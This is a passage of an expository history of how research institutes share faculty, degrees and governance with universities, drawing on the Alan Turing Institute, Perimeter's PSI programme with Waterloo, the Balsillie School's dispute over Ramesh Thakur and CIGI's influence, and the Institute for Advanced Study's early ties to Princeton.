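Few institutes can pay a whole faculty for life. In cheaper joint appointments, the professor's main post stays at the university, which pays most of the salary.

The Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics, in Waterloo, Ontario, employs its own full-time faculty, many of whom hold adjunct posts at nearby universities so that they can supervise doctoral students and, in some cases, qualify for grants. It also has associate faculty, professors at universities in the region, such as Waterloo and McMaster, who divide their time between the two. The university gives associates tenure and expects them to teach, while Perimeter provides colleagues, visitors and time for research. As at the Whitehead Institute, both institutions must agree to appoint the same person. But if the arrangement ends, the physicist still has an ordinary university job, so neither institution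 needs a large financial reserve.

The main weakness of joint appointments is the difficulty of dividing a professor's time. A professor with two half-time posts can easily end up with two full sets of meetings, and a department short of teachers will press for more of the week. It helps if the two offices are close together. An associate who can drive between them in the same day can work regularly with colleagues at both, which would be impossible for someone based in another country.

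The Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico studies complex systems such as economies and ecosystems. It has a small resident faculty and a much larger group of external professors, who work at universities and other institutions around the world and visit for short stays and meetings. The institute chooses the external professors and appoints them for limited terms. Their universities do not have to run a search, hold a vote or grant anything except whatever permission they require for outside activities.

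An external professorship costs the institute very little and gives it access to researchers in far more disciplines than it could afford to employ, but it has little authority over the people who accept. This suits Santa Fe because its work depends heavily on conversation between fields, and a visitor can contribute to that in a week. An institute that had to maintain software, run a laboratory or answer a government's questions at short notice would need people who were regularly present.

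The external title is also weak evidence that a university approves of the institute. When Santa Fe appoints a Harvard economist, Harvard does not evaluate Santa Fe, though the institute still benefits from the economist's reputation.

### The Alan Turing Institute

Britain staffed its national institute for data science, the Alan Turing Institute, with professors on loan from universities, and critics have blamed many of its later troubles on that choice. The government announced the institute in 2014 with £42 million in funding over five years. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder, chose five founding universities: Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick. The institute took rooms in the British Library, and in 2017 it added artificial intelligence to its remit.

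Academics who became Turing fellows or led the institute's programmes kept their main posts at their universities and often spent no more than a couple of days a week at the institute. *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025), an essay circulated on the blog of the security engineer Alec Muffett, gathers complaints about this arrangement from current and former insiders. One former employee called the institute "a set of sole traders" with little reason to collaborate. Others had treated it as "a fancy coffee room". A current employee said the academics had "no skin in the game".

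These quotations are anonymous and come from a hostile essay, but the incentives they describe are easy to see. A Whitehead Member who neglects the institute risks losing a salary and a laboratory, whereas a Turing fellow who did so risked losing at most a title and some research money, and still depended on a department elsewhere for promotion.

| Post | Main employer | Who has to agree to the appointment | What the researcher keeps if the tie ends |
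|---|---|---|---|
| Whitehead Member | The institute, which pays the salary | Institute and university | Depends on the rules of each post |
| Perimeter associate faculty | The university | Institute and university | The university post |
| Santa Fe external professor | A university or other employer elsewhere | Mainly the institute | The main post |
| Turing fellow, under the early model | A partner university | Institute, within its university partnership | The university post |

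The universities' influence at the Turing extended beyond its fellows. According to the essay, the five founders held a majority of seats on its board and had veto rights, and each university had a liaison director whose real job was to get it as much money as possible. In 2019 the five paid in £5 million and received £9.8 million in grants. Newer partners paid in £8 million and got back less than £4 million. The essay treats the surplus as profit, which is a little unfair, since the universities had to do research in exchange. But the founders could help decide how much of that research the institute bought from them.

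This arrangement is the reverse of the one at MIT, where the university controlled the professorships and the institute controlled its own board and money. The Alan Turing Institute was legally separate from its founders, but a board with a university majority would have failed the Australian funder's independence test.

An official review reached a similar but milder conclusion. EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) found strong evidence of high-quality research and recommended at least £15 million a year in further core funding, conditional on four changes, the first to the institute's governance. The panel wanted a board that represented more than the founding universities, and described the existing structure as a barrier to the Turing's national role. Times Higher Education put the verdict more bluntly in its headline, *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not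 fit for purpose’* (2024).

The panel also asked for a "people strategy" to settle what the early appointments had left vague. The institute was to set out what proportion of its staff should be full employees and what proportion should be on secondment (on loan from another employer), how long people should stay, what made someone a "visiting" or "aligned" member, and how it would handle conflicts of interest. The Turing was still working on these questions eight years after it opened, while the Whitehead Institute and MIT had to face most of them before anyone moved in.

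In her foreword to the review, Jean Innes, then the Turing's chief executive, replied that the institute had already updated and streamlined its constitutional documents, and called this a major step towards acting for the whole country. EPSRC said in its foreword that a plan of action was in place. Neither foreword addressed how many fellows should be employees.

The essay's most serious charge is that the institute missed the rise of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and published nothing that mentioned them until early 2023. It attributes this partly to senior British academics who doubted that the approach would work. If so, opinion in the universities mattered more than the fellows' part-time contracts, and full-time employees from the same departments might have made the same mistake. The institute also had a vague purpose from the start, and ministers kept adding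 to it. Santa Fe has relied on external professors for decades without a comparable crisis, so part-time fellows can't by themselves explain the institute's crisis.

Better evidence comes from inside the Turing. Its defence and security programme had its own team and research agenda and operated separately from the rest of the institute. A security researcher at Google DeepMind told the essay's author that the programme's policy centre was "the best bit of Turing". The official panel also praised the centre's work, and it particularly valued the in-house Research Engineering Group. Both groups had a stable core of people, which fits the argument that an institute needs its own staff. However, the defence programme also had close ties to the intelligence agencies and a clearer mission, either of which could explain its reputation.

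The Alan Turing Institute's future remained uncertain after its governance changed. By 2025 it was preparing large redundancies and planning to cut a quarter of its research projects, despite a new £100 million funding settlement the year before. Its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) presented the change as a move to fewer projects with greater potential effect. Employees alleged that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had threatened to withdraw funding unless the institute did more defence research. In August the institute agreed to "step up" that work, as Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) reported, and promised innovation on a scale individual universities could not manage. The promise addressed a complaint made to the 2023 panel that a single university could have done much of the Turing's research, though the panel had also heard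 the opposite.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that includes EPSRC, then commissioned another review. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* again found scientific excellence, but concluded in 2026 that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". The panel wanted the institute to adopt a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence, and to bring back external scientific advice. Its main recommendations covered purpose and oversight, not the terms of fellows' appointments.

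The institute has nonetheless started to recruit the kind of person it used to borrow from universities. In October 2026, The Alan Turing Institute's *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling* advertised a permanent post for a senior scientist to lead work on British-built language models. The post pays £96,000 to £115,000 and includes managing a team of researchers and engineers. The holder will report to one of the Turing's own directors. A month later, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a review had found "positive progress", though the new post was too recent to have contributed.

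## Degree partnerships

A research institute can hire professors and host students, but it usually cannot grant degrees. In Ontario, as in most places, only a body authorized by the legislature or the government may do so, and an institute devoted to one subject seldom has that authority. Even if it did, it would need a registrar and an appeals process for a few dozen students, and would have to persuade employers that its new degree was worth something. It is much easier to partner with a university that already has the authority, the administration and a recognized degree.

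The Whitehead Institute gets its graduate students from MIT, through its professors. The Perimeter Institute runs its own master's programme, Perimeter Scholars International (PSI), and the University of Waterloo grants the degrees. Also in Waterloo, a think tank and two universities set up the Balsillie School of International Affairs, and within three years they were publicly fighting over who controlled it.

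### A year at Perimeter

Students apply to Perimeter in the autumn or winter before PSI starts in September. According to Perimeter Institute's *PSI Frequently Asked Questions*, the application is free and consists of a transcript, a CV, a statement of purpose and the names of at least three referees. For the 2026 intake, Perimeter gave first consideration to applications that arrived by 1 February. That year's call, Perimeter Institute's *2026 Perimeter Scholars International (PSI) Program* (2025), added that candidates might have a short oral interview. Several hundred people apply for about 25 places, so probably fewer than one in ten gets in.

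In practice, Perimeter picks the students, but they must meet Waterloo's rules to enrol in its Master of Science. Perimeter welcomes applicants who know enough physics but have no degree in it, while Waterloo normally requires an undergraduate degree in physics or a related field. Perimeter therefore contacts shortlisted candidates who lack the documents Waterloo needs and discusses each case with them. Language tests are optional in the application, but successful candidates must then meet Waterloo's requirements, and those with low scores may have to take an English course.

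Perimeter's staff do most of the teaching, with help from visiting physicists. The core courses cover subjects such as quantum theory, general relativity and numerical methods, and the electives range from cosmology to string theory. The program also includes a winter school, a week-long group research project with selected researchers. Perimeter's academic staff assess students through oral interviews, homework and participation in tutorials. Every course grade is either "credit" or "no credit", which Perimeter says is meant to discourage "grade-chasing competition". Waterloo therefore receives very little detail about how well each student did, and anyone considering a graduate for a doctorate presumably has to rely heavily on letters from Perimeter.

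Each student also writes an essay based on a short research project that a faculty member supervises, then presents and defends it in public. The rules on topics seem flexible, since one American student did her project with a company.

Teaching ends after about ten months, usually in June, and Perimeter gives the student a certificate. The student remains enrolled at Waterloo until the end of August and receives the master's degree at a later graduation ceremony. Only Waterloo can issue official proof that the student has completed the degree, and it does so around the end of August. A graduate starting a doctorate elsewhere in September may therefore not have that proof until shortly before the doctorate begins.

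Perimeter is also testing a two-year version of PSI. It chooses the participants from the one-year class during their first few months, and plans to publish more details before applications open for 2027-28.

### Who pays and what each side gets

The University of Waterloo gives PSI students scholarships for their tuition, and Perimeter pays for travel, housing, food, books and other expenses. Perimeter's *PSI Financial Support* also lists health insurance and computer equipment. The target for total support is about C$30,000 for a Canadian student and C$40,000 for an international one. Perimeter sets each award in consultation with Waterloo and may reduce it if the student wins another large grant. Waterloo says full support is available to everyone admitted, but Perimeter promises it in a leaflet only to "most" admitted students.

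According to the same leaflet, 85% of students come from outside Canada. At the target amounts, a class of 25 would therefore cost the two institutions about C$960,000 a year. The targets don't separate tuition from living costs, but Waterloo's real cost is probably lower than its share of that total, because a university that awards scholarships for its own tuition mostly gives up income instead of spending cash.

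PSI gives Perimeter a year to look for doctoral students among people it has taught. Students can meet possible supervisors at the institute, then apply for a doctorate, which usually takes about four more years in Canada. Doctoral work is divided in much the same way, according to a slide presentation from Perimeter Institute, with a Perimeter professor supervising the student and a partner university granting the degree. Perimeter also funds a Waterloo scholarship for doctoral students who have completed PSI or an equivalent. University of Waterloo's *Perimeter Institute (PI) Residency Graduate Scholarship* lists it at $23,000 to $32,000 a year after tuition and fees, renewable for up to three years.

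Waterloo gets about 25 carefully chosen master's students whom Perimeter recruits, houses and teaches, and some of them stay for a doctorate. Waterloo controls its entry requirements, its degree and the official record of who has earned one, but it delegates nearly everything else, including the day-to-day grading that universities usually keep for themselves. This carries some risk for Waterloo, because its own full-time staff may hardly have met a student who receives its degree. The risk is small as long as Perimeter selects and teaches its students well, and it has a strong reason to do so because it hopes to supervise some of them for another four years.

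### The Balsillie School and its donor

The Balsillie School began in 2007 as a partnership between Waterloo, nearby Wilfrid Laurier University (Laurier) and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), an independent think tank on international affairs. Jim Balsillie, then co-chief executive of the company that made the BlackBerry, chaired CIGI's board and was the School's main private donor. He and his business partner, Mike Lazaridis, had also supported Perimeter, so wealth from the same company helped make both degree partnerships possible.

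As at Perimeter, only the universities could award degrees. Waterloo offered a master's in global governance, Laurier offered one in international public policy, and the two universities ran a doctorate together. But the universities also employed the School's professors and did the teaching, so CIGI had much less to do with the students than Perimeter has with its own.

Balsillie pledged $33 million to the three partners. In *President's Message*, George Freeman (2012), then president of Waterloo's faculty association, reported that Waterloo was to receive $12.6 million and invest it to earn at least 5%, about $630,000 a year. With that income it had to support six research chairs, at an assumed $150,000 each, and twelve student fellowships at $25,000 each. These would cost $1.2 million a year, so Waterloo had to find the remaining $570,000 itself, nearly as much as the gift brought in each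 year. Laurier had the same terms.

The agreement was also easier for CIGI to leave than for the universities. According to *Investigation Faults Waterloo & Laurier*, an article by the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT), CIGI could decline to take part in a project during the first ten years, and after that could end the agreement if it disagreed with what the universities were doing. If the agreement ended, the universities would still have had the professors, but the donor could, according to Freeman, redirect the unspent endowment.

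The agreement included few details about how to run the School. An advisory board with two members from each partner had to choose the director unanimously, and the director reported only to the two university presidents. Freeman later blamed many of the School's problems on the agreement's vague definitions of the director's role and of the boundary between research and teaching.

### The removal of Ramesh Thakur

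The School's first director was Ramesh Thakur, a scholar of international relations who had been an assistant secretary-general of the United Nations. He was also a fellow of CIGI and a professor at Waterloo. In March 2009 the partners extended his term as director from two years to five. Laurier's president proposed the extension and Waterloo's president seconded it.

Fourteen months later Waterloo dismissed Thakur as director. CAUT asked Len Findlay, an English professor at the University of Saskatchewan, to find out why. Findlay (2010), in *Investigation into the Termination of Dr. Ramesh Thakur*, traced the trouble to October 2009, when Thakur was discussing a possible law programme with the University of Ottawa. Minutes before a meeting on the curriculum, a CIGI manager told Thakur that she had instructions to attend, and he persuaded her not to. By Thakur's account, Balsillie then telephoned,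 angry, and got angrier when Thakur pointed out that he took orders from the university presidents, not CIGI's board.

In late October Cosimo Fiorenza, a tax lawyer on CIGI's board, became responsible for designing the School's governance. He wrote in November that CIGI should be "at the table regarding all of the academic discussions", because the School's areas of study had to fit CIGI's themes and because academic decisions would affect the School's structure and finances. CIGI's executive director, John English, who had supported Thakur, left the same month.

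Waterloo's president, David Johnston, assured Thakur in December that he wanted to reinforce Thakur's leadership. But in January Waterloo's dean of arts, Ken Coates, told Thakur that he had "picked up some intelligence re: future actions by CIGI", and the two discussed terms on which Thakur might step down. Thakur wrote to Laurier's president, copying Johnston and Coates, that CIGI seemed to want a new director and that Waterloo had decided it could not resist. Nobody replied to the message directly. In February Waterloo's provost denied any pressure and authorised a review of Thakur's performance.

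Waterloo used a procedure meant for heads of department, and Thakur refused to accept it. In March he circulated a memo proposing to "quarantine" the School from non-academic institutions. In May the two provosts offered him $100,000 to give up both the directorship and his professorship. He declined, and Waterloo dismissed him as director on 21 May 2010. Five days later CIGI ended his fellowship, which had almost two years left.

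Findlay concluded that a purge at CIGI was the most likely explanation and that the universities had "buckled under pressure". He thought CIGI might have threatened to walk away after ten years, but had no direct evidence of this. He called on all three partners to apologise and recommended that the School's future rules keep CIGI out of academic decisions.

The partners rejected the report. In *BSIA partners strenuously disagree with CAUT report* (University of Waterloo, 2010), they said that Thakur's role had been mainly administrative, that privacy had limited what they could disclose, and that donor influence was "absolutely not an issue". Coates, the dean, and MacLatchy, Laurier's provost, wrote to CAUT's newspaper that the report was "biased and incomplete". They stressed that Thakur had kept his academic post and rank at Waterloo.

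Some of Thakur's colleagues had complained about how he ran the School. Thomas Homer-Dixon, who held one of its CIGI chairs, told Findlay that extending Thakur's term had been "a mistake". Another CIGI chair, Will Coleman, considered the review premature and procedurally flawed. Coates said he was 75% responsible for the dismissal and was comfortable with it. But in November 2009 he had written that the School had exceeded "the most optimistic forecasts", which is hard to reconcile with his judgement five months later that Thakur was holding it back.

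Fiorenza put in writing that CIGI wanted a voice in academic decisions, so the evidence for that is strong. The evidence that this caused the dismissal is circumstantial and rests mostly on timing and on Coates's remark about "intelligence". Findlay investigated alone for an association that defends professors, and several witnesses would not speak on the record. Even so, the partners' account doesn't explain why the dean was discussing Thakur's departure before the performance review began.

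### York University's deal with CIGI

In August 2011, while the Balsillie School was still writing its rules, CIGI signed a bigger agreement with York University in Toronto. It was to create ten research chairs in international law and scholarships for 20 graduate students over ten years. CIGI and the Ontario government each promised $30 million. Tedesco (2012) reported in *Ontario Universities Face Censure Over Ties To Think-Tank* that the University of Ottawa had turned the opportunity down.

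York's agreement gave CIGI power over academic matters. A steering committee was to set the chairs' research areas, funding and research plans, and approve the shortlist from which York could hire. The committee had two members from each side and the programme's executive director, and its decisions had to be unanimous. CAUT reported that professors at York's Osgoode Hall Law School spent months trying to remove these terms, until the administration moved the programme to other faculties in February 2012.

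York then signed two protocols that amended the agreement. If CIGI disagreed with York about a shortlist, a group of independent scholars would decide. York's provost, Patrick Monahan, told staff that CIGI now had no veto and that York's senate committee on academic policy had unanimously endorsed the plan. CAUT agreed that CIGI no longer had a veto over hiring, but said it could still block research areas and research plans. Monahan did not answer this objection in his message, because the protections he listed concern hiring and the chairholders' academic freedom once they were in post.

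By May, York had abandoned the partnership. Freeman, who did not know all the details, blamed a bad first agreement and too little consultation between York's administration and its professors. The agreement was quite specific about who decided what, but it gave an outside body powers that the law professors would not accept. A later promise of independent review did not regain their support.

### The threat of censure

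In February 2012 the senates of Waterloo and Laurier, which govern academic affairs, approved new rules for the Balsillie School. Waterloo, Laurier and CIGI would each have two seats on a six-member board, and a decision would need the support of at least one member from each partner. CIGI could therefore block any decision. The board would choose the director, control the budget, approve the School's research strategy and decide which university programmes could carry its name.

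CAUT considered this a veto over academic matters and began moving towards censure. Findlay, who had investigated the dispute, now chaired the committee that recommended censure. A CAUT censure discourages academics from taking jobs, accepting awards or attending conferences at a university. The association had censured only 12 universities since 1968. On 27 April 2012 its council voted to censure Waterloo and Laurier in November unless they changed the School's rules. CAUT also objected that the donor agreement obliged the universities to consult CIGI about candidates for chairs and fellowships.

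The Cord's *WLU still under threat of censure* reported that only Freeman, the president of Waterloo's faculty association, voted against. His association had tried to save Thakur's job two years earlier. Freeman argued that the School was really a research centre next to a set of university programmes, and that the universities still did all the hiring and teaching. On this view, the veto only stopped any two partners from bullying the third. His association had also obtained an amendment at Waterloo's senate clarifying that the board could not veto research topics arising from normal curriculum changes.

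The universities said much the same. Wilfrid Laurier University's *Laurier and Waterloo respond to CAUT motion* (2012) said the allegations had "no basis in fact". Waterloo's president wrote in a local newspaper that the board had no authority over employing faculty, individual teaching and research, or academic programmes, and that Balsillie had never tried to interfere with academic freedom (University of Waterloo, *Waterloo Region Record article on Balsillie School governance*).

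### The memorandum

The two universities and CIGI signed a memorandum of understanding between 10 and 17 October 2012, and CAUT's council unanimously dropped the threat the following month. CAUT's *McGill, Wilfrid Laurier, Waterloo Actions End Threat of Censure* and a later study, CAUT's *Open for Business* (2013), describe the terms of the memorandum and of the rules it clarified:

- The universities have exclusive authority over curriculum, student recruitment, admissions, evaluation, degrees and the employment of faculty.
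- CIGI, the School, its board and its director have no authority over "any academic matter whatsoever" in the School's degree programmes.
- The director has no decisive role in appointing professors or selecting students.
- The board has the final say over the School's budget and operations only where they are non-academic.
- The universities distribute the School's internal research money through peer review, and neither the board nor the director decides who gets it.
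- Individual research projects do not need the board's approval.
- Professors keep the academic freedom they have at their own university.
- If a dispute concerns an academic programme, the university that runs the programme settles it. Other disputes go to the board, then to the heads of the three partners, and finally to arbitration.

CIGI kept its two seats, its ability to block the choice of director, and an equal say in which programmes carried the School's name. The board still had to endorse the research strategy, though the strategy was deliberately general.

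The two sides disagreed about whether the memorandum had changed anything. Homer-Dixon told the student newspaper that the dispute had been "completely unnecessary" and that the original rules stood "word for word". CIGI's Fred Kuntz said the protections had been there all along. CAUT's executive director, James Turk, replied that if this was what the partners had always meant, they could have put it in writing two years earlier. Deborah MacLatchy, Laurier's provost, took a middle position, saying in The Cord's *Local universities free from censure* that people who work closely on a document can come to assume that everyone else will read it as they do.

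Homer-Dixon was right about the text of the rules, and the memorandum mostly repeated what Waterloo's president had said in a newspaper that spring. But the newspaper article did not bind CIGI. A future director in Thakur's position could show a donor the memorandum, whereas Thakur could cite only his reporting line. The word "non-academic" also settled an ambiguity about the budget, since a board with unlimited control over money could influence teaching without voting on a course.

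### Twelve agreements

*Open for Business* reviewed the School alongside eleven other partnerships between Canadian universities and outside bodies, mostly companies, donors and governments. CAUT checked each agreement against principles its council had adopted in April 2012, the month it threatened Waterloo and Laurier.

| What CAUT looked for | Agreements that had it |
|---|---|
| Specific protection for academic freedom | 5 of 12 |
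| Complete university control of academic matters | 6 of 12 |
| Unrestricted right to publish, apart from a short delay for patents | 5 of 12 |
| Text public when the university approved it | 2 of 12 |
| Required disclosure of conflicts of interest | 1 of 12 |
| Regular public assessments | 0 of 12 |
| Peer review of research funding | 1 of 7 research agreements |

Seven of the twelve agreements therefore had no specific protection for academic freedom. Professors working under them may still have been protected, because employment contracts often cover academic freedom. The sample was also far from random. CAUT started with about twenty partnerships, but most of the universities refused to hand over their agreements, so it had to use freedom-of-information laws. It left out agreements that were too heavily redacted to analyse, and outsiders can't check whether those were worse, as they may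 well have been.

One of the twelve shows how a university can keep control of its degrees and still lose control of research. The Vancouver Prostate Centre is a separate legal entity, but nearly all its scientists are professors at the University of British Columbia. The drug company Pfizer had no say in curriculum, student admissions or hiring. But under a research agreement worth $9 million over three years, research plans needed the unanimous approval of Pfizer, the university and a public cancer agency, which had one vote each. Pfizer could also review papers before publication and require the scientists to remove its confidential information. Exclusive control of "academic matters", if that meant only courses, students and hiring, would not have prevented any of this.

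CAUT threatened to censure the Balsillie School's partner universities. Nineteen months later, it called the School one of two models for other universities, but noted that the School had no independent public assessments and that the director's annual reports did not seem to be public.

### Waterloo's partnership principles

In 2010, Findlay urged both universities to write clear guidelines for donors and partnerships. Freeman later found that Waterloo already had a decent guideline on donations, which people had forgotten.

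Waterloo adopted general rules for partnerships in November 2025, fifteen years after Findlay's report and for a different reason. Students and staff had questioned its partnerships during the war in the Middle East, particularly one with Technion, an Israeli university. The University of Waterloo's *Report of the Task Force on Principles for Institutional Partnerships* (2025) found that offices handled partnerships differently, which made it hard to answer such questions consistently.

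The resulting *Statement and Procedures on Principles for Institutional Partnerships* (University of Waterloo, 2025) has nine principles, which cover the university's mission, autonomy and academic freedom, safety, human rights, mutual benefit, legal compliance, intellectual property, the environment, and reconciliation with Indigenous peoples. The task force defined autonomy as Waterloo's ability to set its own research and educational priorities. It also wanted partners to respect academics' right to research, teach and publish without undue outside pressure.

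Anyone who wants Waterloo to enter or renew an institutional partnership must now document how the partnership meets each principle. The president reports on partnerships once a year to the board of governors and the senate. Complaints go first to the executive responsible for the partnership and then to the president. The president sets up a working group to investigate an allegation only in "exceptional, acute situations."

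Partnerships with Perimeter and CIGI presumably fall under these rules, since they are links between institutions. Under the rules, Thakur would have had a principle to cite, but his complaint would have gone to the same senior administrators who were deciding his future. The rules also don't specify whether a partner may sit on a board or vote on a research strategy, the points CAUT and the universities argued about for two years.

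### Did clear control make the difference?

PSI has run for more than fifteen years, apparently without a comparable public dispute. A clear rule that the university controls academic matters probably doesn't explain this, because Waterloo has handed far more academic work to Perimeter than Waterloo or Laurier ever gave CIGI.

| Task | PSI | Balsillie School since the memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing students | Perimeter, within Waterloo's entry rules | The universities |
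| Teaching | Perimeter staff and visitors | University professors |
| Grading | Perimeter staff | The universities |
| Awarding degrees | Waterloo | Waterloo, Laurier or both |
| Running the organisation | Perimeter | A board with equal seats for all three partners |

CAUT's principles would bar researchers employed by a partner organisation from recruiting or evaluating students, but Perimeter's staff do both. Its professors' adjunct posts may weaken the objection, but on a literal reading PSI breaks a rule that the Balsillie School follows. A partnership can therefore be peaceful without exclusive university control.

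Giving the universities control in writing doesn't seem to be enough either. In 2009 Thakur formally answered to the two university presidents and told Balsillie so, but he still lost his job as director. Clearer rules might have helped him, since he constantly felt unsure whom he reported to and had no firm guidance on which partner was responsible for what. But if Findlay was right about the pressure from CIGI, the universities already had the authority to resist it and chose not to.

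Money better explains why they might have given in. If Perimeter ended PSI, Waterloo would lose about 25 master's students a year, and few of its own professors would be affected. If CIGI left the Balsillie School, Waterloo and Laurier could each be left with six chairs but without the endowment that paid for about half their cost. An institute has much more influence over a university that can't afford to lose it, whatever the terms of their agreement on academic matters.

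The subject matters too, because CIGI exists to influence policy and so had a reason to care what the School studied. Theoretical physicists have few political opponents, and Perimeter's founders are unlikely to care which side wins an argument about string theory. PSI also has only two partners, and Perimeter runs the programme with its own staff, whereas Thakur had to satisfy two universities and a think tank that also employed him as a fellow.

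The history of the Balsillie School of International Affairs gives some support to the case for clearer rules. The School still operates, and it describes the same division of labour as the memorandum: the universities employ the faculty and offer what are now four programmes, while CIGI contributes expertise and contacts. But the School had already replaced its director by 2012, and the objections CAUT published that year concerned powers CIGI might use and included no new example of interference since Thakur's removal. The lack of further interference may owe as much to embarrassment on all sides as to the memorandum.

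If dependence on the partner's money was the main problem, the most useful of CAUT's principles would require a partner that leaves early to keep paying the project's staff for an agreed period. That principle has little to do with academic control. The rules and memorandum that CAUT praised do not cover how the Balsillie School would end.

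## Visiting arrangements and informal ties

An institute can benefit greatly from a university without sharing professors or degrees with it or signing a contract that links the two. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey, has done so for more than ninety years. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it has "close, collaborative ties" with Princeton University, but "there are no formal links between the two institutions". It has about thirty permanent professors, in history, mathematics, the natural sciences and social science, and some 200 visitors a year, whom it calls Members.

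Beatrice Stern's *A History of the Institute for Advanced Study 1930-1950*, which draws on letters and interviews, shows that the Institute's relationship with Princeton University began with a quarrel over hiring. The Institute commissioned the history in 1955. Its *Finding Aid for the Beatrice Stern research files* explains that the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought the manuscript accurate but unflattering to the Institute, and declined to publish it while many of the people in it were alive.

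### Why the Institute went to Princeton

Louis Bamberger and his sister, Caroline Fuld, sold their department store in Newark in 1929 and wanted to found a medical school. Their advisers consulted Abraham Flexner, an authority on medical education, who persuaded the siblings to fund an institute of pure research instead and became its first director. The siblings still wanted it in or near Newark. In the winter of 1931-32, Flexner asked some forty scholars and educators what kind of place would suit it. None recommended Newark, and most advised a site close to a university, with easy access to a library.

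One trustee hoped for an actual association with a university. Flexner replied that friendly personal relations would benefit both sides, but a legal tie would destroy the Institute because the university's graduate school would absorb it. "We want and need neighbors, but we want absolutely to preserve our identity," he wrote. Princeton's president and the dean of its graduate school had privately told him they agreed. The trustees formally chose Princeton as the Institute's location in October 1932.

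The university also had one of the two leading mathematics departments in the country. Aspray (1988), in *The Emergence of Princeton as a World Center for Mathematical Research, 1896-1939*, credits this to decades of hiring promising young researchers and to a research fund that gave the department $600,000 in the late 1920s. An early recruit, Oswald Veblen, had tried in the mid-1920s to raise money for a mathematical institute with four or five senior members who would do little or no teaching. He thought it could work inside or outside a university.

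### Hiring from the neighbour

Flexner's first choice to lead the mathematicians was George Birkhoff of Harvard, who accepted twice but stayed at Harvard. Flexner then turned to Veblen with some reluctance. The mathematician Steve Batterson explains in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Opening Day, October 2, 1933* that Flexner wanted Princeton as an ally, and hiring away its leading mathematician was a poor way to begin that relationship. Veblen accepted in June 1932 for $15,000 a year, 50% more than Princeton paid, and kept his Princeton office.

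Veblen then pressed to hire two more members of his old department, James Alexander and Solomon Lefschetz. Flexner objected that moving people around the same town added nothing to American scholarship, but Veblen went ahead and asked Alexander directly. After that, in Stern's view, neither institution could really resist, since the university would probably have lost a professor who learned that it had blocked such an offer. Flexner let Princeton choose which of the two to keep, and it chose Lefschetz.

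On 9 January 1933 Flexner wrote to John von Neumann, who held a half-time professorship at Princeton University, that the Institute would not hire him. A few days later Hermann Weyl, a German mathematician who had accepted a post, withdrew. By the end of the month the Institute had hired von Neumann after all. Weyl also came, after Hitler took power. When the Institute opened on 2 October 1933, the three professors at its first meeting were Veblen, Alexander and von Neumann, all of whom had come from Princeton University.

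The professors who stayed at Princeton resented the Institute's higher salaries and its pensions, which extended to widows. In a late attempt to calm them, the Institute paid Alexander only what Princeton's best mathematics chair would have paid. Princeton's trustees and officers were also angry. Bamberger and his advisers eventually promised Henry Duffield, the university's acting president, that the Institute would hire no more Princeton professors.

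Those involved kept the promise secret, presumably because Princeton would have struggled to recruit people who knew that the best-paid jobs in town were closed to them. Harold Dodds, Princeton's next president, later said that its professors must be as free to better themselves as Harvard's. The founders and the university had in effect limited professors' careers without their knowledge, so the professors could not object. A written affiliation agreement might have contained the same term, but the faculty would have had some chance of finding it.

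The informal tie may also have hurt the career of Luther Eisenhart, the dean who handled the Institute's requests on Princeton's behalf. Many at the university had expected him to become its president in 1933. Stern mentions an assumption that the Institute's hiring helped prevent this, though she offers no document to prove it.

Eisenhart nevertheless saw advantages for the university. He told Flexner that the Institute should judge Princeton's mathematicians on merit alone, as long as the university's trustees let him replace anyone who left. If the Institute brought in young mathematicians on temporary appointments, his department could also get to know them before deciding whom to hire. The alumni magazine argued in October 1932 that Flexner would have hired Einstein anyway, so the question was whether Einstein would live in Princeton or Berlin.

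### Six years in Fine Hall

From 1933 to 1939 the Institute's mathematicians worked in Fine Hall, the university's new mathematics building. The alumni magazine called the arrangement a loan, but Batterson writes that the Institute rented the space, and Stern calls the Institute a paying guest. The university seems to have offered the rooms as a favour and charged some rent for them.

Students enrolled at either institution could attend mathematics teaching at both without paying a second admission fee. The two faculties shared a library and jointly edited a journal, the *Annals of Mathematics*. Everyone met for tea at about four, and the university department paid for it from its research funds, on the theory that the conversation helped research. *Adventures in Fine Hall* (Graham, 2017) draws on interviews with people who had been there. One of them, Israel Halperin, recalled that refugee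 mathematicians from Europe seemed to head for Princeton first because both institutions were there.

The university also gave the Institute an audience for its lectures. While still in Germany, Weyl had worried that an institute with so few students could not fill a lecture room, and Flexner promised that Princeton's graduate students would help. This only partly worked. According to Graham, attendance at one of Weyl's courses fell to three, and Weyl threatened to cancel it if the number dropped any further. When one of the three was ill, the other two brought in a janitor to keep the class at three.

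As a guest, the Institute had some obligations that no contract mentioned. Flexner warned Einstein and his wife, Elsa, that publicity about their non-academic activities could harm the university as well as the Institute. Princeton had no authority over Einstein's politics, but because it was hosting the Institute, Flexner had a reason to try to restrain them.

Aspray compares Princeton in the 1930s to an exclusive and highly productive mathematical club. He writes that the atmosphere changed after the war, when the university had grown and the Institute had its own building, Fuld Hall, on the edge of town. Other American departments were also catching up, so the move can't fully explain why Princeton became less exceptional. But researchers who share a building will meet far more often than those a mile apart, and few universities have office space to spare for an institute.

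### Einstein's employer

The public was confused about the relationship before the Institute opened. *Albert Einstein; Only a Guest* (1933), a short notice published in the Princeton Alumni Weekly that March, explained that Einstein would not be joining Princeton's faculty and that the university "may take neither credit nor blame" for anything the Institute did. The magazine thought this would interest both the alumni who feared Einstein's political ideas and those who wanted Princeton to have the credit for employing him.

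The correction had little effect. That October, *Time* reported Einstein's arrival under the headline "Einstein to Princeton". The *Princeton Alumni Weekly* told its readers again that the Institute had "no organic connection with Princeton". Samuel Gelfman enrolled at the university in 1949 to study physics with Einstein, and later wrote to the magazine that he had not known the Institute was separate.

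In 2003 the Institute's spokeswoman told The Daily Princetonian, the student newspaper, that people commonly assumed the Institute was part of the university. The university's archivists still have a page on the subject, Shen's *Dear Mr. Mudd*, which answers a reader who has heard that Einstein taught at Princeton.

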